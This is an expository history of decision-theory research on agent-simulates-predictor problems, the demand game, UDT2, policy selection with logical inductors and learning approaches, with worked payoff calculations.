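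In May 2011, Slepnev published Drescher's problem along with a formal model of it. The agent generates every proof up to length M and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor generates every proof up to length N, which is much smaller than M. If it can prove what the agent will do, it fills the large box or leaves it empty accordingly. The predictor also has an axiom that the agent lacks, stating that the agent's proof system is consistent, or free of contradictions.

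The predictor can't run the agent, but it can reason as follows:

1. The agent has enough time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that the large box holds some amount, X dollars.
2. It will therefore prove that taking one box yields X and taking both yields X + 1,000.
3. If it takes one box anyway, it must also have proved that one box yields more than X + 1,000.
4. These two results about taking one box contradict each other, so together they prove that the agent doesn't take one box. But if the agent does take one box, its proof system can also prove that, by tracing the agent's run. The system would then be inconsistent.
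5. By the extra axiom, the system is consistent. The agent therefore takes both boxes.

The predictor leaves the large box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. This argument takes hardly any longer when M is very large than when it is small, so the predictor can understand an agent it could never simulate.

One reader objected that the extra axiom gives the predictor an unfair advantage. If the agent had an equivalent axiom about the predictor, each system could prove the other consistent and use this to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can do this, so both systems would be inconsistent. The predictor needs its extra axiom to prove what the agent will do. So the predictor in this model has less computing power than the agent but stronger axioms.

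Another reader pointed out that the model didn't specify what happens if the predictor finds no proof either way. Someone proposed that the predictor search only for a proof that the agent takes one box, and fill the large box only if it finds one. According to a reply in the same thread, the agent would still take both boxes for the same reason as before, unless the agent also limited which proofs it looked for.

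### More computing power against stronger axioms

In 2015, the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire presented a version of the model in which the agent and the predictor could swap advantages. It uses two sets of axioms, PA and ZFC. ZFC is the set theory that most mathematicians treat as the foundation of their subject, and it is much stronger than PA. It proves every theorem of PA and also proves that PA is sound, which PA can't prove about itself.

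One party searches all proofs in PA, of any length, while the other searches only proofs in ZFC up to some large length N. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, or both boxes if it finds none. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both. It fills the large box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

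The results depend on a lemma. Let P be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that P finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

P returns 1 if and only if PA proves that P returns 1.

"Short" here means a length of about log N, which is roughly the number of digits in N. If N is 10^100, a proof of length proportional to log N can fit on a few pages, although nobody could write out 10^100 steps.

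The proof has two halves. If PA proves that P returns 1, then P does return 1, because PA is sound, which ZFC proves. Conversely, if P returns 1, it does so within N steps, and PA has a proof of this that lists every step. That proof would be enormous, and one commenter noted that it must be even longer than LaVictoire had estimated, since each line has to describe the computer's whole memory. But the ZFC proof can be short, because it only has to show that the long one exists.

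The lemma makes precise the difference between simulating an agent and reasoning about it in general terms. A search through proofs in PA finds what a program does by writing out its steps, while a short proof in ZFC relates the program's result to what such a search would find.

**The agent has ZFC and the predictor has PA.** By the lemma, the agent can prove that its taking one box is equivalent to PA proving that it does. The predictor searches all proofs in PA, so it will find such a proof if one exists and fill the large box. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000.

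But the agent first looks for a proof that an action leads to $1,001,000. It can also prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, because a sound system won't prove that an agent takes one box when it takes both. If it found a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, the two results together would prove that it doesn't take both boxes. Yet finding that proof would make the agent take both boxes, so ZFC would be inconsistent. The same kind of argument rules out a proof that taking one box leads to $1,001,000 or that taking both leads to $1,000,000.

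Assuming that ZFC is consistent, the first proof the agent finds shows that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and the agent takes one box. Because its search is finite, PA can prove that it does so. The predictor finds this proof and fills the large box.

**The agent has PA and the predictor has ZFC.** The predictor now has the limited search, so the lemma applies to it. ZFC proves that the predictor fills the large box if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor can then consider both possibilities:

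- If the large box is full, PA proves this. The agent then finds a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and finds no such proof for taking one box. It takes both.
- If the large box is empty, PA proves this too. The agent then finds a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, and finds no proof of anything better. It takes both.

Both arguments are short enough for the predictor to find in its limited search. The predictor therefore proves that the agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the large box empty. The agent takes both and gets $1,000.

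| | Agent has ZFC | Agent has PA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| Agent takes | One box | Both boxes |
| Large box | Full | Empty |
| Agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

LaVictoire's sequel, *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, gets the same results without a limit on proof length, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. It gives the party with ZFC a halting oracle, and strengthens PA with every true statement of the form "every number n has property F", where F is a property that a finite calculation can check. One such statement is that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, which means that PA is consistent. PA can't prove this, but it is an axiom of the strengthened system. The lemma holds here too, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of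 N.

The agent that gets $1,000,000 uses ZFC and has less computing power than its predictor, while the agent that gets $1,000 uses PA and has more. Because their axioms also differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. The ZFC agent can't search far enough to work out the forecast directly, but it can prove how the forecast depends on its own choice. The PA agent can prove what the forecast is, so it treats the forecast as settled.

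### Should the agent trust its predictor?

One commenter raised an objection that applies to both Slepnev's and LaVictoire's models. The agent that takes both boxes can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so for all it can prove, the predictor may have filled or emptied the large box based on a false theorem. An agent that can't rely on the forecast has no obvious reason to give up $1,000, so perhaps it is right to take both boxes.

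The objection is partly convincing, because the case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor's reliability. In LaVictoire's second case, the large box is empty because ZFC proves that the agent takes both boxes. If the agent took one box, ZFC would have proved something false. Anyone who accepts ZFC considers this impossible, but PA can't rule it out. An agent reasoning in PA can only conclude that if it took one box, the predictor would have been wrong and the agent would get nothing.

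The commenter still found the result worrying, because the agent proves that taking one box leads to $0 and doesn't prove that it leads to $1,000,000. An agent that only lacked information about its predictor might be unable to prove anything about what taking one box would yield.

Doubt about the predictor can't be the whole explanation either. In the standard problem, an agent that reasons with probabilities should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so it doesn't need to be certain that the predictor's axioms are sound. In LaVictoire's second case, even complete trust in the predictor wouldn't help an agent that has already computed that the large box is empty, because taking only that box would yield nothing.

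A programmer can't solve the problem by giving the agent an axiom that ZFC is sound. The predictor's argument requires ZFC to prove that the agent's axioms are sound. If those axioms included the soundness of ZFC, ZFC would have to prove its own soundness, which it can't do if it is consistent. The predictor could no longer use the lemma, and if it found no other proof of what the agent would do, it would leave the large box empty.

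### The demand game as an argument against UDT

Soares and Fallenstein describe several limits of proof-based UDT. The algorithm can recognise a good policy only if there is a proof of its outcome, and there may be none if the environment involves chance. PA may also be too weak if other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do. They then use the demand game to show that the algorithm can choose badly even when it has a proof for every policy.

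The human writes 9 without running the agent's program, so in the environment program the human returns 9 whatever the agent does. The agent has no inputs, so its policies are just the numbers from 0 to 10. The algorithm searches for a proof that some number leads to $10, then to $9, and so on down. PA proves that every number above 1 leads to $0, since the sum would exceed 10. The search first succeeds at $1, with a proof that writing 1 leads to $1, so the agent writes 1.

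Soares and Fallenstein conclude that it "seems unsatisfactory that increased predictive power can harm an agent", but they don't propose a fix. The larger problem, in their view, is that the algorithm can misjudge other programs. Suppose it evaluates a program that always returns "low", when "medium" would pay more and "high" would pay most. PA proves that this program never returns "medium", so it also proves that if the program returns "medium", it gets the highest payoff. The algorithm may therefore select "medium" as the best policy.

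The loss in the demand game comes from a proof that writing 5 leads to $0. The agent finds this proof by running the human's part of the program and adding 9 to 5. The proof doesn't assume anything about what the agent will write, so it isn't spurious, and Nesov's rule has no effect on it. Slepnev's halting-oracle model defines the optimal action as the one with the highest payoff that the agent's formal system can prove. By that definition, writing 1 is optimal. If writing 1 is a mistake, the definition must be missing something.

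More generally, Soares and Fallenstein thought it far from obvious that "what would happen if the agent chose this policy" means the same as "what follows logically from the statement that it chooses this policy". In their version of the demand game, the two might differ because the human relies on a reputation that presumably reflects how UDT agents behave. An environment program that contains only the human's final reasoning leaves this out.

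The agent gets less than the human, but to show that predictive power harms it, we also need to show that it would get more with less predictive power. This requires varying the accuracy of one player's predictions and seeing how that player's own payoff changes.

### A smaller game with an imperfect predictor

In December 2015, the forum thread about a version of the demand game with numbers from 0 to 3 included a calculation of this kind. The rules are the same, except that the sum may not exceed 3. The thread compares writing 1, which it calls cooperating, with writing 2, which it calls defecting.

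| | Predictor writes 1 | Predictor writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker player writes 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| Weaker player writes 2 | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

The first amount in each cell goes to the weaker player. Suppose the predictor foresees the weaker player's number with probability p and plays the best response to the number it expects. If the weaker player writes 1, they get $1 whether or not the predictor foresees it. If they write 2, the predictor writes 1 with probability p, and the weaker player gets $2. Otherwise the predictor expects a 1 and writes 2, and both get nothing. Writing 2 is therefore worth $2p on average, which is more than $1 if p is greater than 1/2.

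The weaker player thus takes the larger share against any predictor that is right more than half the time. If p is below 1/2, the weaker player writes 1, and if p is exactly 1/2, they are indifferent.

We can work out the predictor's expected payoff the same way if we assume it is equally accurate about both numbers. When its accuracy p is below 1/2, the weaker player writes 1. The predictor then gets $2 if it foresees this and $1 if it doesn't, for an average of 1 + p dollars. When p is above 1/2, the weaker player writes 2. The predictor then gets $1 if it foresees this and nothing if it doesn't, for an average of p dollars. Its expected payoff therefore drops from $1.50 to $0.50 as its accuracy passes 1/2, and then rises to only $1 for a perfect predictor.

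### Accuracy in the full demand game

The full game needs an assumption about what the predictor does when it fails to foresee the demand. Suppose, for example, that the predictor foresees the weaker player's number with probability p and plays the best response to it. Otherwise, it learns nothing and writes 5.

If the weaker player writes 5 or less, the sum never exceeds 10, so they always get what they ask for. The best of these demands is 5, which guarantees them $5. If they ask for more than 5, they get it only when the predictor reads their number, which happens with probability p. The best of these higher demands that still leaves the predictor a reason to give way is 9, which gives the weaker player $9p on average. Demanding 9 is therefore better than demanding 5 if p is greater than 5/9, or about 0.556.

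| Accuracy p | Best demand | Weaker player expects | Predictor expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.55 | 5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.56 | 9 | $5.04 | $0.56 |
| 0.80 | 9 | $7.20 | $0.80 |
| 1.00 | 9 | $9.00 | $1.00 |

The predictor expects $5 as long as its accuracy is below 5/9. At 5/9, its expected payoff drops to about $0.56, then rises slowly to $1 as accuracy increases. The weaker player gains almost nothing at the threshold, because a demand of 9 is worth only just over $5 there. Most of the money the predictor loses goes to nobody, because the players now ask for too much in four games out of nine. Higher accuracy reduces this waste, but nine-tenths of the money saved goes to the weaker player.

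The weaker player moves directly from demanding 5 to demanding 9. A demand of 6, 7 or 8 succeeds exactly as often as a demand of 9 but yields less, so anyone who takes the risk should ask for 9. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore cause a large loss.

The threshold also depends on what the predictor writes when it can't read the demand. If it writes 3 instead of 5, the weaker player can safely demand 7, so demanding 9 is better on average only if 9p is greater than 7, which means p is above 7/9. A predictor that asks for less when uninformed can be more accurate before the weaker player switches to 9, but it gets only $3 when its accuracy is below the threshold.

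### What the predictor is and what the opponent believes

So far, the weaker player has known the predictor's accuracy. If their number doesn't depend on that accuracy, better prediction never lowers the predictor's expected payoff. Against someone who always writes 9, the predictor expects p dollars, so it gains from every improvement. Against someone who is equally likely to write 3, 5 or 7, a predictor that always writes 5 gets $5, $5 or nothing, an average of about $3.33. A predictor that reads the number gets $7, $5 or $3, an average of $5.

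The predictor's actual accuracy can differ from what the weaker player believes it to be. Suppose the predictor reads every number correctly, but the weaker player believes it does so only half the time. The weaker player writes 5, because a demand of 9 seems worth only $4.50, and the predictor gets $5. Now suppose the predictor reads the number correctly only half the time, but the weaker player believes it never fails. The weaker player writes 9, and the predictor expects $0.50, which is less than any predictor in this illustration expects when its opponent is justified in demanding 9.

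Greater accuracy therefore helps, or at least doesn't hurt, the predictor if the opponent's move stays the same. As in Chicken, the predictor loses because the opponent knows how accurate it is, which makes demanding 9 worth the risk.

These calculations assume that the predictor acts on what it reads. But if readings were sometimes wrong, a predictor that was certain the weaker player would demand 5 might dismiss a reading of 9 as an error, as the follower does in Bagwell's game with noisy observation. The weaker player would then have no reason to demand 9, no matter how rare the errors were.

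A predictor might also read a 9 correctly and refuse to give way. A commenter in the 2015 thread suggested adding randomness to the UDT agent's decisions and checking whether 9 was still the best demand. The person who had posed the problem treated this as a reduction in accuracy, and the weaker player's calculation is the same in both cases. If a predictor reads every number correctly but gives way to a 9 only half the time, a demand of 9 is worth $4.50, so the weaker player writes 5. The predictor then gets $5 without losing accuracy, if the weaker player knows how it will respond. But once it has read a 9, refusing costs it a dollar, so a proof-based UDT agent won't refuse.

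## 2011 to 2019: attempts to stop the agent from acting on what it has computed

To refuse a demand for 9, an agent has to decide to refuse before it works out that the demand is 9. An agent using UDT1 or UDT1.1 can't do this, because neither theory lets it choose how long to calculate. In January 2011, Dai proposed UDT2, which lets the agent choose this.

### UDT2: choosing a program to become

In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai describes UDT2, in which the agent chooses a program to turn itself into and how many steps to think before doing so. Dai thought an agent has to make both choices anyway, the first to improve itself and the second to use its computing power efficiently.

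In his sketch, the mathematical intuition M runs continuously and the agent interrupts it at intervals. At each interruption, the agent queries M for what would follow if the agent became program T now, for every possible T, and becomes the program with the highest expected utility. One of these programs lets M run for another period and then queries it again, so the agent can also choose to keep thinking.

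Dai designed UDT2 for the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma in which agent A has 10^100 steps, agent B has far more, and both defect because B can't avoid simulating A. He suggested that both agents become a program he called K. K simulates the original A and B for a limited number of steps, cooperates if both turn into K within that limit, and otherwise defects. K only has to check what each agent turns into, so it never has to simulate itself.

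Suppose that A becomes K. With the payoffs used earlier, B can do one of two things:

- B becomes K within the limit. Both programs find that both agents became K, so they cooperate and get 2 each.
- B does something else, or takes too long. A's program defects, so B gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

B should therefore become K. It can still simulate A, and doing so in time does no harm, because B sees a rule instead of a fixed move. B also gains nothing by running the simulation until A has to answer. K's time limit has to fit within A's 10^100 steps, so if B waits that long, it misses the deadline and sees A defect.

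UDT2 can also coordinate the two numbered copies. As long as M predicts that both copies will choose the same program, each becomes a program that returns A on input 1 and B on input 2. UDT1.1 gets the same result by not using the input until the end, a rule that UDT2 doesn't need.

Dai thought that UDT2 solves ASP too, but skipped the details. The reasoning is presumably that M may know the predictor is reliable before it has worked out the forecast. Becoming a program that takes one box would then be worth about $1,000,000. Thinking for longer would be worth about $1,000, because the agent would eventually compute the forecast and take both boxes, and the predictor would have foreseen this. So the agent stops thinking and takes one box. It could also stop early in Dai's time-limited problem, where Omega's simulation runs out after 10^100 steps.

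This works only if M already understands the problem at the first interruption but hasn't yet computed the forecast. UDT2 doesn't specify when that interruption should come. Another weakness is that K cooperates only with K. If A chooses a time limit of a billion steps and B chooses two billion, they have become different programs and both defect. Agents that choose programs therefore still need a way to settle on the same equilibrium. When Dai reposted the proposal, he wrote that he was "not very happy with it currently", but didn't explain why.

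### Deciding before the forecast is known

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) looked for a way to keep an agent from learning the forecast too soon. The paper starts from the classic argument that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt. If such a universal predictor existed, a program could simulate the predictor's forecast of its own behavior and do the opposite. An agent can use the same trick, which Nesov called the diagonal step, against any ordinary predictor it can simulate.

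Nesov's rule against spurious proofs is a diagonal step in which the agent takes any action it proves it won't take. The original version needed a halting oracle. The 2012 version avoids this by applying the rule only to the first M steps of the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent has a correct proof of length L that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and a spurious proof of the same length that it yields nothing. Together they prove, in a little more than 2L, that the agent doesn't take one box. If the rule covers proofs of this length, the agent then takes one box, which would make its axioms unsound. So if the axioms are sound, the spurious proof doesn't exist. One reader objected that M is part of the agent's code, so raising M might also lengthen the proofs. Nesov accepted that this could happen with some designs.

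For ASP, Nesov proposed that the agent should keep the predictor's forecast unpredictable to itself:

1. The predictor searches for a proof that the agent takes one box. It forecasts one-boxing if it finds one, and two-boxing otherwise.
2. The agent reasons for M steps. If it proves in that time that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it takes both boxes.
3. If both parties' axioms are sound, the agent won't find such a proof. A forecast of one-boxing requires a proof that the agent takes one box, but the agent would be taking both.
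4. The agent may still prove a conditional statement, that if it takes one box, the predictor forecasts one-boxing. It then takes one box straight away.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would forecast two-boxing, since the agent takes both boxes if it learns that the predictor has forecast one-boxing. Dai added that if the predictor does forecast one-boxing, an agent that enumerates enough proofs must discover this, because one of those proofs is a record of the predictor's run. Nesov replied that the agent doesn't take enough steps to simulate the predictor. M is tiny compared with the agent's full capacity, and an agent that decides within M might be simple enough for the weak predictor to follow.

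Nesov's proposal would give the agent the kind of conditional knowledge that the human has in the demand game, and leave the other player's move open while the agent chooses. One of the open problems he listed was to prove that the agent and the predictor both settle on one-boxing. Dai also raised the problem that the agent has to know which parts of the world are opponents whose moves it should avoid predicting, and he thought this might be fatal. Nesov suggested that the agent could treat every fact as it treats an opponent's move, provided it could still predict what would follow from each of its own choices.

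Some agents have no early stage at which they can decide. In *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, the agent with more computing power has an oracle that immediately answers whether a statement follows from its axioms. So there is no period when the agent understands the predictor but hasn't learned the forecast, and it still takes both boxes.

In Drescher's first variant of ASP, from 2016, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a complete simulation of the predictor before it says "one box" or "two boxes". An agent that looks for provable payoffs has to check the simulation before it can prove that any answer is worth more than zero, and by then it knows the predictor's forecast.

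The person whose algorithm Drescher criticised replied that the agent could split its output into two decisions, first committing to one box and then finishing the simulation. The predictor could follow the agent as far as the commitment and prove that nothing the agent computed afterwards would change its choice. But the agent would need some way to decide which splits to consider and how much computing power to spend on each. It might also have trouble proving in advance that it would output a correct simulation, since it is hard for an agent to prove such things about itself. Leaving that task to a simpler subroutine might help.

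In Drescher's second, harder variant, the description of the problem is encrypted, and the key is the complete simulation of the predictor. The agent can't commit to taking one box before it has the simulation, because it doesn't yet know that there are any boxes. It would have to use the simulation to read the problem and then ignore the simulation when choosing. Drescher asked what principle an agent could use to decide which of its conclusions to set aside, and the algorithm's proposer had no good answer.

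Stopping early doesn't help here. One reader of Slepnev's model had already noted that the trouble comes from using the proof of the forecast, not from generating it. An agent could in principle handle the encrypted problem by deciding beforehand how it would use whatever it later found, instead of choosing an action before it had found anything.

### Choosing early how to use later conclusions

Such an agent has to understand its predictor before it learns the forecast. Abram Demski, who later co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, doubted that an agent that relies on proofs could do this in general. It would have to choose early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's search won't reach a false result. Until it has checked this, it can't rule out getting $1,001,000. According to Demski, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length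 makes it very unlikely that any moment meets both requirements.

Demski thought logical inductors have a better chance. A logical inductor is a program that gives every statement in a formal language a probability and refines these probabilities over time, as *Logical induction incomplete* explains in its commentary on the paper that introduced them. It works like a market in which traders, which are also programs, buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement proves true, and its price is the statement's probability. The inductor sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose nobody has computed the trillionth digit of pi. A trader who expects such digits to be even about half the time can profit if the market prices them very differently, so the price for "the digit is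 even" should be close to 50 cents. Dai had assumed a subroutine like this in 2009 without knowing how to build one.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed an agent that consults the same inductor twice:

1. The agent runs the inductor for m = f(n) steps, where n is the total time it has and f(n) is much smaller, such as log n.
2. It uses these early probabilities to pick the policy p with the highest expected payoff, E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p).
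3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps and gives the resulting probabilities to the policy, which returns an action.

In the formula, E_m is the expected value after m steps and U(x) is the agent's payoff in problem x. The agent considers any problem in which it would choose its policy after m steps, rather than problem n specifically, because n may be too large for the early market to have priced statements about it. The agent occasionally tries a random policy to learn the payoffs of policies it wouldn't otherwise choose. This is enough to solve the choice between $5 and $10, because an agent that expects nothing from taking the $10 will eventually take it as an experiment and discover its mistake.

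In Demski's version of ASP, the predictor runs the same kind of inductor as the agent, but for g(n) steps, fewer than the agent's n. LaVictoire's agent and predictor also had different axioms, but here they differ only in computing power, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger axioms. The predictor fills the large box if it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can follow the calculation the agent uses to pick its policy, and it responds to that policy. The agent therefore picks a policy that gets the box filled.

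The best such policy takes both boxes almost 5% of the time. The predictor still fills the large box, and the agent's expected payoff is about 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,050. If the predictor instead fills the large box in proportion to its confidence, a policy of taking one box with probability q has an expected payoff of $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q). This is highest when q is 1, so the agent always takes one box.

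But the outcome depends on f. Suppose the agent has a trillion steps and the predictor has a million.

| Agent picks its policy after | What its early probabilities reflect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | Almost nothing | An arbitrary policy |
| 10,000 steps | That the forecast depends on the policy | One box, $1,000,000 |
| 10 million steps | The forecast itself | Both boxes, $1,000 |

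An agent that waits 10,000 steps before choosing its policy would fail against a predictor that runs for only 5,000, because the agent would already know the predictor's forecast. Against a weaker predictor, the agent has to choose its policy earlier, when it understands less.

Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi involves the same trade-off. The agent pays Omega if the digit is too hard to compute in f(n) steps. If f grows more slowly, the agent also pays for easier digits, but it takes longer to reach sensible policies and must take seriously possibilities that a little more thought would have ruled out. *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* describes this as a choice between thinking longer to decide better and thinking less to keep more control over one's surroundings. Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because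 it offers no guidance on how to choose f.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for problems like ASP at the beginning and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough for the agent to recognise them. Years later, Richard Ngo proposed adding a stage in which an even earlier market would choose how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that each extra stage gives more protection against learning too much, but leaves more to a selector that has very little information. He thought the problem has no general solution, because an agent can't know which information it should ignore unless it has already thought about that information or happened to start with the right beliefs.

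Soto's argument doesn't rule out a choice of f that works well in the problems an agent is likely to meet. But Demski pointed out that an agent that ignores too much may let beings that don't exist influence its actions, while one that ignores too little misses chances to cooperate.

Demski's "planting flowers" problem shows how early an agent may need to choose. A creator wants an agent that will plant flowers, so it examines the agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. The creator corresponds to the predictor in ASP, and the agent's existence corresponds to the money in the large box. The agent has to choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists. If it starts with axioms about its own code, or with sense data, it may already be too late to do so.

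### Policy selection in games

Policy selection lets an agent in the demand game choose between insisting on 5 and yielding based on what it later computes about the human, including why the human writes 9. It could yield to someone who would write 9 against anyone, and insist on 5 against someone who writes 9 only because they expect it to yield. It would then get $1 from the first person and, if the second understands the policy, $5 from the second. But this gives the second person a reason to seem like someone who would write 9 against anyone.

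If the agent can't distinguish the two, it has to rely on an early estimate of s, the probability that the human detects its policy and responds to it. As before, it insists if that estimate is above 0.2. The simulation that later reveals a 9 doesn't change its answer, because the policy already specifies what to do in that case.

Demski expected that a plausible policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be to cooperate with a slightly higher probability than the agent expects from its opponent. Two agents that do this push each other towards full cooperation. This isn't quite an equilibrium, since each would gain by cooperating slightly less than the policy requires. Demski also thought the outcome could shift dramatically if the players chose their policies after different amounts of thought, but he hadn't worked out how. The agent and the weaker player in the demand game also choose their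 policies after different amounts of thought.

### Why an early state helps

The early stage gives the agent an answer to "what would happen if I followed this policy?" Someone looking at a decision problem from outside can put in different agents and compare the results. An agent inside the problem can't do this, because it is one particular agent in one particular world, and if it computes enough it finds out which. Demski argued that returning to a state of partial ignorance recovers the outside view. The agent can compare what the human would write under each policy until it computes the human's number, after which it finds the same number under every policy. Soares and Fallenstein had suspected that logical implication was the wrong way to evaluate policies. Demski replied that ordinary conditional probabilities are enough if the agent takes them from an early enough stage. But no stage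 is uniquely correct, so the answer may depend on which one the agent uses.

Asymptotic Decision Theory, another proposal for agents with logical inductors, had similar aims. Demski saw policy selection as a way to achieve those aims, because policy selection solves ASP without going badly wrong in games between agents. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, from 2018, calls the theory a possible step forward but notes that basic questions about its performance were unresolved.

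Demski also described a problem that policy selection probably can't solve for any growing f. In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if the agent crosses only because it is trying a random policy. An agent that deliberately chooses to cross is therefore safe. But it can reason as follows:

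1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields 0. The agent would then choose not to cross.
2. If it crossed anyway, it would be doing so at random, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would yield 0.
3. So if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, crossing yields 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields 0.

The agent stays put and gets 5. A slower f only delays when the early market finds this proof. Paul Christiano doubted the argument and proposed testing it with a market in which a trader who wants to cross starts with 90% of the money. Demski expected that trader to go bankrupt once the market accepted the proof, but agreed that someone should check.

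The troll punishes the agent for exploring rather than for predicting too well, so the problem is only loosely related to ASP. But it shows that an agent can still reach a harmful conclusion about its own policy after finding a way to ignore the other party's move.

### Learning from repeated play

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies which strategies agents can learn from experience, argued for a different approach to ASP in a 2019 discussion with Demski. She said the result depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts. If a weak predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent has enough computing power to model it completely. The agent will discover that taking one box for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box, so it will learn to take one box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's code and ignores what the agent does, the agent will learn to take both boxes.

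Kosoy had never been convinced that the purely logical version of ASP is fair. She had once joked about a "predictor" consisting of a single line of code that always defects, with a comment saying that it defects only because it knows the agent will. The agent's choice cannot affect such a program, whatever the comment says, so the agent might as well ignore it. Apart from the comment, the program is the same as Yudkowsky's piece of cardboard with a D on it. Demski agreed that a predictor can be too weak to be worth responding to.

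Suppose the large box starts empty, and in each later round the predictor fills it only if the agent took one box in the round before. Let d be the present value of a dollar received in the next round. Taking both boxes every time is worth $1,000/(1 − d), and taking one box every time is worth $1,000,000d/(1 − d). One-boxing is better if d is above 0.001, so learning is enough to make all but an extremely impatient agent take one box.

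The demand game can be repeated in the same way. Suppose the human keeps writing 9 as long as the agent yields, but switches to 5 once the agent has insisted on 5. Always yielding is worth $1/(1 − d). Insisting earns the agent nothing in the first round and $5 in each later round, which is worth $5d/(1 − d), so insisting is better if d is above 0.2. The thresholds for d, 0.001 and 0.2, are the same as those for s in the one-shot versions. Repetition gives the agent a reason to insist even when it already knows that the human has written 9, because its earnings also depend on what the human writes in later rounds.

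Demski objected that this makes the agent's behaviour depend on how much it cares about the future. An impatient agent takes both boxes, although it would rather have been an agent that predictably takes one. Kosoy replied that an agent that values the present so highly is right to take both, since it gets what it wants most. Demski then asked about the last such problem the agent expects to face. No later reward depends on its choice, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the large box empty. If both parties know which round is last, the same reasoning can apply to the round before it, and so on, until the agent loses the benefit of one-boxing in many rounds.

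Demski therefore wanted a theory under which the agent chooses correctly in its first encounter with a predictor. The predictor could be a logical inductor that has never met the agent but has read its code and learned from similar problems. Kosoy saw a tension in this, because an agent with much more computing power could simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it forecast. Demski answered that the agent would have no motive to do this, even though it could, so the predictor needn't expect it. Kosoy then asked how the agent would know that the predictor is reliable. If the agent learns this by meeting many predictors in succession, it will also learn that one-boxing earns more.

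Demski suggested that the agent could gain this experience by thinking. Before facing ASP, it could spend part of its time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, trying to do well in each one separately. It might notice that it does better in some of them when it decides early, and then decide early in the real problem. If it noticed too late, it would probably have to take both boxes.

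Kosoy found this reasonable and outlined how an agent might learn it. In her model, which she called Turing reinforcement learning, the agent has a computer and chooses which programs to run. The agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a predictor that can see the agent's state at the start of each round. The predictor simulates the agent and copies the move it foresees. If the agent runs a program that takes too much computation for the predictor to simulate, the predictor may fail to forecast the agent's move, in which case it defects.

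The agent can learn that the predictor cooperates if the agent cooperates and runs no programs that need a lot of computation. This hypothesis covers only part of what happens, but with the usual payoffs it guarantees the agent 2 per round. The agent can also learn exactly how the predictor responds to each state the agent might be in. That hypothesis guarantees only 1, because it doesn't specify which state the agent will be in. The agent follows the hypothesis with the better guarantee and cooperates, even though it could have simulated the predictor in full.

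The argument assumes that the agent can't get more than 2 by exploiting the predictor, and that the agent considers from the start that running a program might affect the world in some way besides producing an answer. UDT2 let the agent choose how long to calculate, while in Kosoy's model the agent learns from experience which calculations keep the predictor from cooperating.

Kosoy later developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which hypotheses can leave parts of the world unspecified and an agent looks for the best payoff it can guarantee. She explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent's hypotheses have to be simpler than the agent itself, because it must be able to work with all of them, so it can't completely model a world that includes itself. In ASP, the agent can model the weak predictor completely, but not its own future choices, on which the predictor's forecasts depend.

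Kosoy also described a one-shot game that works like repeated play. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's code. Both programs must have a provisional answer ready at every moment, and the game ends at a random time. A program can start by cooperating, simulate the other, and copy the other's answers as they appear. If the game is likely to last long enough, two such programs are in equilibrium. A faster program can't delay its choice until it has seen the other's final answer, because any answer could be the final one.

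Her predictor in the Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one in ASP, follows a fixed rule and has nothing to gain by holding out. But the human in a repeated demand game could gain by continuing to write 9 after the agent starts to insist, getting nothing for several rounds in the hope that the agent learns to yield first.

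## 2019 to 2026: what happens when both players try to commit first

Policy selection lets an agent decide how to respond to a demand for 9 before it computes that the human will write 9. But the human can also choose a policy early. In June 2019, Demski argued that neither UDT nor policy selection handles the case where both players do this.

### Choosing without looking

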